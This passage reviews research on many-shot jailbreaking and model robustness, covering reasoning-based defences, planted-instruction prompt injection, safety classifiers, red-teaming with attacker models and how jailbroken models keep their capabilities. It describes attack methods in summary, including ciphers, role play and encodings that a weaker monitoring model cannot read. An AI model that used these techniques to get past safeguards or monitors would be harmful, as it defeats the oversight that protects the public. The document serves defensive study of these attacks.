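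In the main many-shot test, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked part of the prompt. The attacker filled that part with examples of wrong answers, such as the correct answer plus one. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given attack length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

When the attacker tried to make the model give seven times the correct answer, the attack's success rate first rose as the model reasoned more, then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think that with very little reasoning the model could not work out what the attacker wanted. Disguised requests follow the same pattern, in that the model needs some ability for the attack to work but can resist it once it has more.

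However, more reasoning brought no clear improvement on harmful requests. The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% of the time on a reworded version. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to ambiguity. A mathematics problem has one right answer, but even human graders often disagree about whether a response to a harmful request breaks the rules. More reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it may not help if the rule is unclear.

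The mathematics test also resembles prompt injection more than a typical jailbreak, because the prompt includes an instruction about which text to ignore. In an ordinary many-shot attack, nothing marks the examples as untrustworthy. The test is good evidence that reasoning helps a model follow an explicit instruction despite hundreds of contrary examples, but weaker evidence that reasoning helps a model keep refusing harmful requests.

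Human attackers did have more trouble when o1-preview reasoned for longer. Forty people tried to get it to break OpenAI's content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each level on 80 prompts that had worked at the others:

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
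|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest, but the differences between the middle levels mean little because there were so few prompts per level. The extra reasoning only slowed attackers down, since even at the highest level they succeeded after about 23 attempts on average.

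More reasoning makes every response slower and more expensive. Unlike most defences, it also improves the model's performance on ordinary tasks, so developers may use it anyway. The protection depends on the model doing the reasoning, and Zaremba and colleagues suggest watching for responses with unusually little reasoning.

### Limits of the reasoning defence

Longer reasoning similarly helped open models follow clear instructions but did little to help them refuse harmful requests. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 reasoning models and raised the limit on their reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When prompts told QwQ-32B to ignore planted instructions, the share it ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. The models' responses to harmful requests changed little, and Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of them at every limit.

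The result changes if an attacker can read the reasoning. For this case, Wu and colleagues counted any harmful or planted content in the reasoning as a failure, and found that longer reasoning made the models less robust. Robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% for one model with 14 billion parameters, and robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points across the models.

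Their explanation is that every token is another chance to write something harmful. If the chance is *p* for each token, the chance of at least one such token in *L* tokens is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

If *p* is one in ten thousand, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The measure is strict, because a model may mention a planted instruction only to reject it. Wu and colleagues accept that the practical risk depends on what the attacker wants. Someone seeking dangerous information could use it wherever it appears, whereas a planted command usually has to affect the final answer or an action. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide their models' reasoning, but many open models show theirs.

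McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that reasoning helps mainly when a model already has some resistance to the attack. They start from a weak result by Zaremba and colleagues, in which the largest amount of reasoning tested reduced the success rate of images altered to fool a model only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning cannot recover the right answer if the attack has already distorted the model's perception of the input.

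To test this, they told three image-reading models to ignore text planted in an image, while using an optimised attack to make the models repeat it. They measured how unlikely the attacker's text remained after 300 steps, so higher values mean more resistance. In the model with the most adversarial training, the instruction raised the value from 12.4 to 21.1. In a model with moderate adversarial training, the value barely changed, from 7.0 to 7.2. In a model with no adversarial training, the attack succeeded despite the instruction. Model size did not explain these results.

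These attacks change the pixels of an image, which is very different from adding examples to a prompt. But if the same principle holds for many-shot jailbreaking, more reasoning would add to the benefit of training against the attack and could not replace that training.

### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

A classifier can block a harmful answer even if the examples have persuaded the model to write it. The attack then succeeds only if the model complies and the classifier misses the result:

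attack success rate = P(model complies) × P(classifier misses the answer).

If the classifier misses 5% of harmful answers however long the prompt is, the attack can never succeed more than 5% of the time. In the power law, the classifier adds −log(0.05), or about 3.0, to *K* and leaves the exponent unchanged. Anil and colleagues named a higher *K* as the alternative to a lower exponent. Because the classifier does not change the model's weights, the model keeps its full ability to learn from examples.

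Using a classifier takes extra computation and blocks some harmless requests, and the size of both effects depends on what the classifier screens. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, can screen prompts, responses or both. For English, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that screening both cut unsafe answers by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals. Screening only the responses cut unsafe answers by 75% and raised false refusals by 25%.

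Anthropic built classifiers for the narrower purpose of blocking information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on artificial data generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the response as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that the response classifier mitigates. This classifier never reads the prompt, so the harmful examples there cannot influence it directly.

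The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version of the defense, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. However, that version refused too many harmless requests for practical use. A later version, which these people did not attack, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation.

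Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that got past both classifiers because neither examined the prompt and the response together. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which judges the response in the context of the prompt. A cheaper version used two stages, with a small classifier checking everything and passing about 10% of exchanges to a larger one. Paid testers then looked for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions:

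| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate halved, but testers found only two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier, so chance alone could explain the difference from the older system. Testers also needed longer to find an attack that got all eight questions answered on the exchange classifier. They found one after 100 hours, compared with four on the older system after an average of 27 hours each. On the two-stage system, testers in the reward programme found no such attack, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

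The final system adds a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe screens all traffic, and a second stage combines it with a separate classifier. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight questions that were comparable in detail to an unguarded model's.

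This system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. Some of those were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals should be lower. The system needed about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the older pair, which had added 23.7% overhead, so the final system's overhead would be roughly 1%.

How well classifiers keep up with improving models depends on how well they can interpret what they screen. Cunningham and colleagues used versions of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, to guard the more capable Claude Opus 4. Alexander Wei and colleagues had warned that a safeguard less sophisticated than its model could miss requests that the model can interpret. But developers can also build new classifiers from better models. Upgrading the larger classifier cut the cost of running the system to about a third,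 while the two-stage version stayed about as robust as the exchange classifier.

Getting past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. A more capable model might lose less accuracy, or might still be dangerous after losing as much.

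Classifiers like these also block only the kinds of content their developers choose to target. A model protected by Anthropic's weapons classifiers could still learn from its prompt to insult users or to answer personality questions as a psychopath would. Many-shot jailbreaking produced these behaviours most reliably in Claude 2.0.

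## Comparisons across released and deployed models

Experiments on a single family of models can keep the training constant, but few families come in enough sizes for such experiments. Comparing released models from different developers covers many more models, including the commercial ones that most people use. However, these models differ in their training and safeguards as well as their capability.

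### What a correlation across models can show

Researchers usually summarise such comparisons with a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to +1. A positive correlation between size and attack success means that larger models tended to be easier to attack, and a negative one means that they tended to be harder. A value near zero means that size is a poor predictor of attack success.

This helps someone who has to choose among existing models. A developer wants to know something else, namely what would happen if a model became more capable while its safety training stayed the same. A correlation can't answer that, because newer models tend to be more capable and also better trained and guarded. Take four invented models:

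| Model | Score on a capability test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, small | 30 | 40% |
| 2024, large | 50 | 50% |
| 2026, small | 60 | 10% |
| 2026, large | 80 | 20% |

In both years, the attack success rate is ten percentage points higher for the large model. Yet the correlation between capability and attack success across all four models is −0.61, because the developers' defences improved between 2024 and 2026. A researcher who saw only the last two columns would conclude that more capable models are harder to attack.

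The confound can also work in the opposite direction if companies release more capable models before their defences have caught up. Models from one family also share much of their training, so ten models from two families provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

### Correlations with model size

HarmBench, an early large comparison, tested 33 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters against 18 attacks in 2024. Later researchers have reused its harmful requests many times. It left out models small enough to run on a phone. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 of these, from 15 families and with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. It put 70 harmful questions to each model in 12 ways, including asking directly. The average success rate was above 40% for 36 of the models, and 22 of them answered more than half of the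 questions when asked directly.

Model size was only weakly correlated with attack success overall (+0.11), a result chance could easily produce among 59 models. The correlation was higher, at +0.44 and +0.50, for two attacks written in meaningful language. The smallest models may have looked safe against these attacks only because they could not understand the prompts. Even these two correlations leave at least three quarters of the variation in attack success unexplained.

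Differences in training mattered more. In most cases, models that were only fine-tuned were 10 to 40% more robust than counterparts that also went through direct preference optimisation. Ehghaghi and colleagues similarly found that Tulu 3 became easier to attack after preference training. Wang and colleagues also found that a larger training corpus made models more robust to simple attacks but had no effect on advanced ones.

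Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found a correlation in the opposite direction. They ran 250 attack prompts on each of seven open models from five developers and scored the responses in two ways. They used another language model to judge whether each response contained harmful content, fully or in part. They also used a simple program that counted an attack as successful unless the response was very short or contained a standard refusal phrase.

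| Model | Parameters | Fully or partly harmful | Fully harmful | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |

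On the main measure, which counts partly harmful responses as successes, the correlation between model size and attack success was −0.64. This was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), since with seven models a correlation has to reach about −0.79. If only fully harmful responses count as successes, the same calculation on the published rates gives about +0.32, so the larger models come out as slightly easier to attack.

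The results for Llama 3.1 show how much such rankings can depend on the scoring method. The program rated it the most vulnerable of the seven, while the language model rated it one of the safest. Most of the gap arose because the program's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes. Llama 3.1 wrote at least 49 of its refusals with curly ones, so the program counted them as successful attacks. Niloy and Rahaman treat the language model's scores as provisional too, since a person who did a preliminary check found much less harm than the model had.

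In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded less often on average against OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model (31.2%) than against the 20-billion-parameter version (39.5%). Llama 3.1 70B was easier to attack than either (45.8%), so training seemed to matter more than size across model families.

### Attackers and targets of different capability

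These comparisons use the same attacks on every model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues also varied the attacker. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target language models, with 29 different targets. The attacker writes prompts meant to talk the target into complying, and in most of the methods it revises them after seeing the target's response. The researchers first fine-tuned the attackers so that they would not refuse to take part.

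The researchers tested each pair on 50 requests from HarmBench. They counted an attack as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and kept the result of the best of four attack methods. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

Attackers' success rose almost linearly with their capability. It correlated most strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of the exam, which fits an attack based on persuasion, although the correlation doesn't show that knowing psychology makes a model a better attacker. More capable targets were harder to break. The best result any attacker achieved fell slowly as the target's score approached 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly beyond that point.

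To describe this, the researchers used the capability gap between an attacker with score *a* and a target with score *t*. Both scores go through the logit function, logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the attack success rate (ASR) then follows

logit(ASR) = *k*[logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] + *b*.

The median values across the targets, leaving out Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B, were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. They give these predictions:

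| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 65% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |

With the attacker fixed at 60%, success falls from 65% to 8% as the target improves. If the attacker then improves to match the target, success rises to 31%. Under this formula, improving a model protects it from current attackers but not from more capable future ones. A system that a company leaves unchanged therefore becomes easier to attack each time someone releases a stronger open model.

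Four targets, the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, were much more robust than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that training had made Llama 2 refuse too readily, including some harmless requests, and that Llama 3 8B had received adversarial training. Later, more capable Llama models lacked this extra robustness, so a developer's newer models are not always better defended.

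### Fixed attackers and fixed attacks

The finding that weaker attackers have more trouble with stronger targets is compatible with the finding that larger models are easier to attack with many-shot jailbreaking. In the experiments of Panfilov and colleagues, every prompt depends on the attacker's skill. A many-shot prompt needs very little skill and relies on the target's ability to learn from the examples. A more capable target therefore puts a persuasive attacker at a disadvantage, but it may also learn better from the examples in a many-shot prompt.

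The formula's fit for any one target also doesn't show how that target's capability affects attack success. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each target, so the target's score is constant within each fit. Subtracting a constant from the attacker's score only shifts the curve sideways, and the fit would be equally good without it. A smooth curve for one target therefore shows only that stronger attackers succeed more often against it.

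Across targets, exam scores accounted for 83% of the variation in vulnerability (R² = 0.83) once the researchers had left out the four exceptions. The trend from the Qwen 2.5 family also predicted results for commercial reasoning models that were not used to fit it. This pattern is stronger than either of the correlations with size, but the same confound applies, because the commercial models are the most capable targets and probably had some of the most thorough safety training. The researchers say they would have preferred to measure defence by the amount of computation used for safety training, but developers rarely disclose it.

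They also used the formula to forecast how often human attackers will succeed. If a person is treated as scoring 89.8% on the exam, the formula with median values predicts 31% success against a target with the same score, 11% against one that scores 95%, and under 1% against one that scores 99%. The forecast is weak because it assumes that an exam score measures a person's skill at attacking models, when people also reuse and share any trick that works and can get help from a language model. The researchers acknowledge that their four methods do not cover everything a human attacker might try.

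### How long experts need to break deployed systems

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses expert attackers to test commercial systems. In May 2024, it found that basic jailbreaks worked on leading chatbots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of work on more than 30 systems.

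The institute looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests to a given model. It also requires the answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It found one for every system it tested, so a simple count of successes can't distinguish between systems. What varied was the time that experts needed. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, adds further comparisons to the ones in the report:

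| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent systems from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

The last row is the most useful for separating capability from defences because it compares requests to a single model, whose capability is the same for each. Companies had put extra effort into blocking answers about biological misuse, and experts needed about thirty times as long to get them as they did for other harmful requests. This difference is nearly as large as the one between the two systems released six months apart, so differences in defences alone could have produced that one too.

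Time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. The experts used an already public vulnerability against the first system but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second, which explains part of the fortyfold difference. Once the new jailbreak is known, the next attacker may need only minutes. The experts also get better with practice, so later systems look weaker than they would have if the same people had tested them a year earlier.

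AISI separately compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks submitted to a public competition. More capable models were slightly more robust, but GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). The institute attributes most of the differences to the effort and money that companies put into their defences.

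This appears to conflict with the R² of 0.83 that Panfilov and colleagues found, but several differences between the tests could explain it. Their targets ranged from very weak open models to leading commercial ones, and a correlation usually shrinks when the models are closer together. They also left out four exceptions. Their attackers were language models that most of the strong targets outperformed, while the competition's attacks came from people. If capable people are still better at such attacks than the models they target, the capability-gap account predicts only a gradual decline in attack success, which differences in safeguards could easily hide.

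Greater capability can help the attacker when a model becomes more capable than its safeguards. AISI gives the example of an attacker and a model conversing in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Alexander Wei and colleagues had warned of the same problem.

### Developers' tests of their latest models

Developers publish their own robustness results, which cover newer models but are harder to compare. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

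GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI credits new safety training for its higher score. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had concentrated on safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that read its activations, and it then invested more in the model's own refusals for Astra. A test of refusals would reflect this later work much more than the earlier safeguards, so Sol's lower score could be partly due to OpenAI's focus on those safeguards.

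OpenAI also describes Astra as more robust over longer interactions, which matters for attacks that depend on accumulated context. The company tested the model against jailbreaks found in earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated attacks. Resisting old jailbreaks is weak evidence of robustness if the developer has already used them to improve its training. The new rounds are more informative because they can find attacks that the training did not cover.

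Neither result shows how current models respond to hundreds of harmful examples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) divides its jailbreak tests into static and multi-turn sets and has no section for many-shot jailbreaking. The static set could include many-shot prompts, but a single score for the whole set would not show whether attack success rises with the number of examples.

Outside research gives some evidence on a slightly older model, GPT-5.4. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) found that the model resisted plain harmful examples but not every reframing of them.

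Comparisons of commercial products are also difficult because one model can come with different safeguards, as with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. On a plot of robustness against capability, the two would have the same capability but could have very different robustness.

A model's refusals can change quickly, as tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio show. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, SecureBio received several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards (SecureBio, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*). An early variant with its classifiers switched off rarely refused requests about evading screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused in comparable tests. SecureBio told OpenAI about this on October 30 and received updated variants on November 6. With its classifiers off, the updated model refused every request on the same test. The variants with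 full safeguards had refused throughout.

In this test, refusals went from rare to universal within about a week while the underlying model stayed the same. An outside researcher who tested only the early variant would have found the newer model far less safe than its predecessor, and might have attributed the difference to capability. The test used harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, so it does not show that the update made the model harder to attack.

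*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes an independent test that ran four types of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, with three language models voting on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way had almost no effect. Most successes came from attacks that revised their prompts in response to the model's answers, so a comparison using only fixed attacks would have made both models look safer than they were.

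### What a jailbroken model can still do

An attack success rate counts all successes equally, although some help the attacker more than others. Shortly after the launch of Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a draft framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Severity depends partly on how good the model's answers are after the attack succeeds.

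Many jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate, as Cunningham and colleagues saw in Claude Opus 4. If the loss of accuracy were the same for every model, developers could rely on it as protection.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that the performance a model loses when jailbroken shrinks as models become more capable. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most came from experienced attackers who had worked against real safeguards, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers. The researchers measured accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, with and without each jailbreak. For every combination, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

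When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Part of the difference comes from whether a model can decode the disguised request. In transcripts from three of the models, the ability to decode a request was strongly correlated with correct answers, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. For jailbreaks without ciphers, such as role play, the loss dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model up, then stayed below 10%.

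As a result, a falling success rate can hide an unchanged risk. In percentage points, the average losses were 20.4 for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 for Opus 4.6. Together with the relative losses, these imply that Haiku answered roughly 62% of the questions correctly without a jailbreak and 41% with one, while Opus went from about 92% to 85%. Suppose that an attack worked on 20% of attempts against Haiku and only 10% against Opus:

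| Model | Attack success (invented) | Accuracy when jailbroken | Correct answers per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20% | about 41% | about 8 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 10% | about 85% | about 8.5 |

Opus would be twice as hard to jailbreak, but the attacker would get as many correct answers from it. The most capable models can also answer questions that weaker ones always get wrong, and this is not included in the table.

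The comparison is limited because only Opus 4.6 used the maximum amount of reasoning, so its small loss may be due as much to the reasoning as to the model. Multiple-choice questions are also much easier to score than the long, practical answers that an attacker would want. The loss was larger on questions that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on GPQA's hardest set and 12.0% on a test that mainly requires knowledge of biology. In a preliminary experiment with an agent carrying out a task in several steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost an average of 40% with some of the jailbreaks, so jailbreaking may still considerably reduce performance on long tasks.

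It is also uncertain how far the result applies to many-shot jailbreaking. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt generally reduced accuracy more, with a correlation of 0.69. A many-shot prompt can add tens of thousands of tokens, far more than a short disguise. But its examples are in plain language and show the model what a good answer looks like, so they may reduce accuracy less than a cipher of the same length.

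In February 2026, AISI announced that it had developed an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It was the strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested. On three models protected by Anthropic's classifiers, it got 92 to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. The jailbreaks that evaded the classifier most successfully did not degrade the models' answers more than the others did. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks will make a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release.
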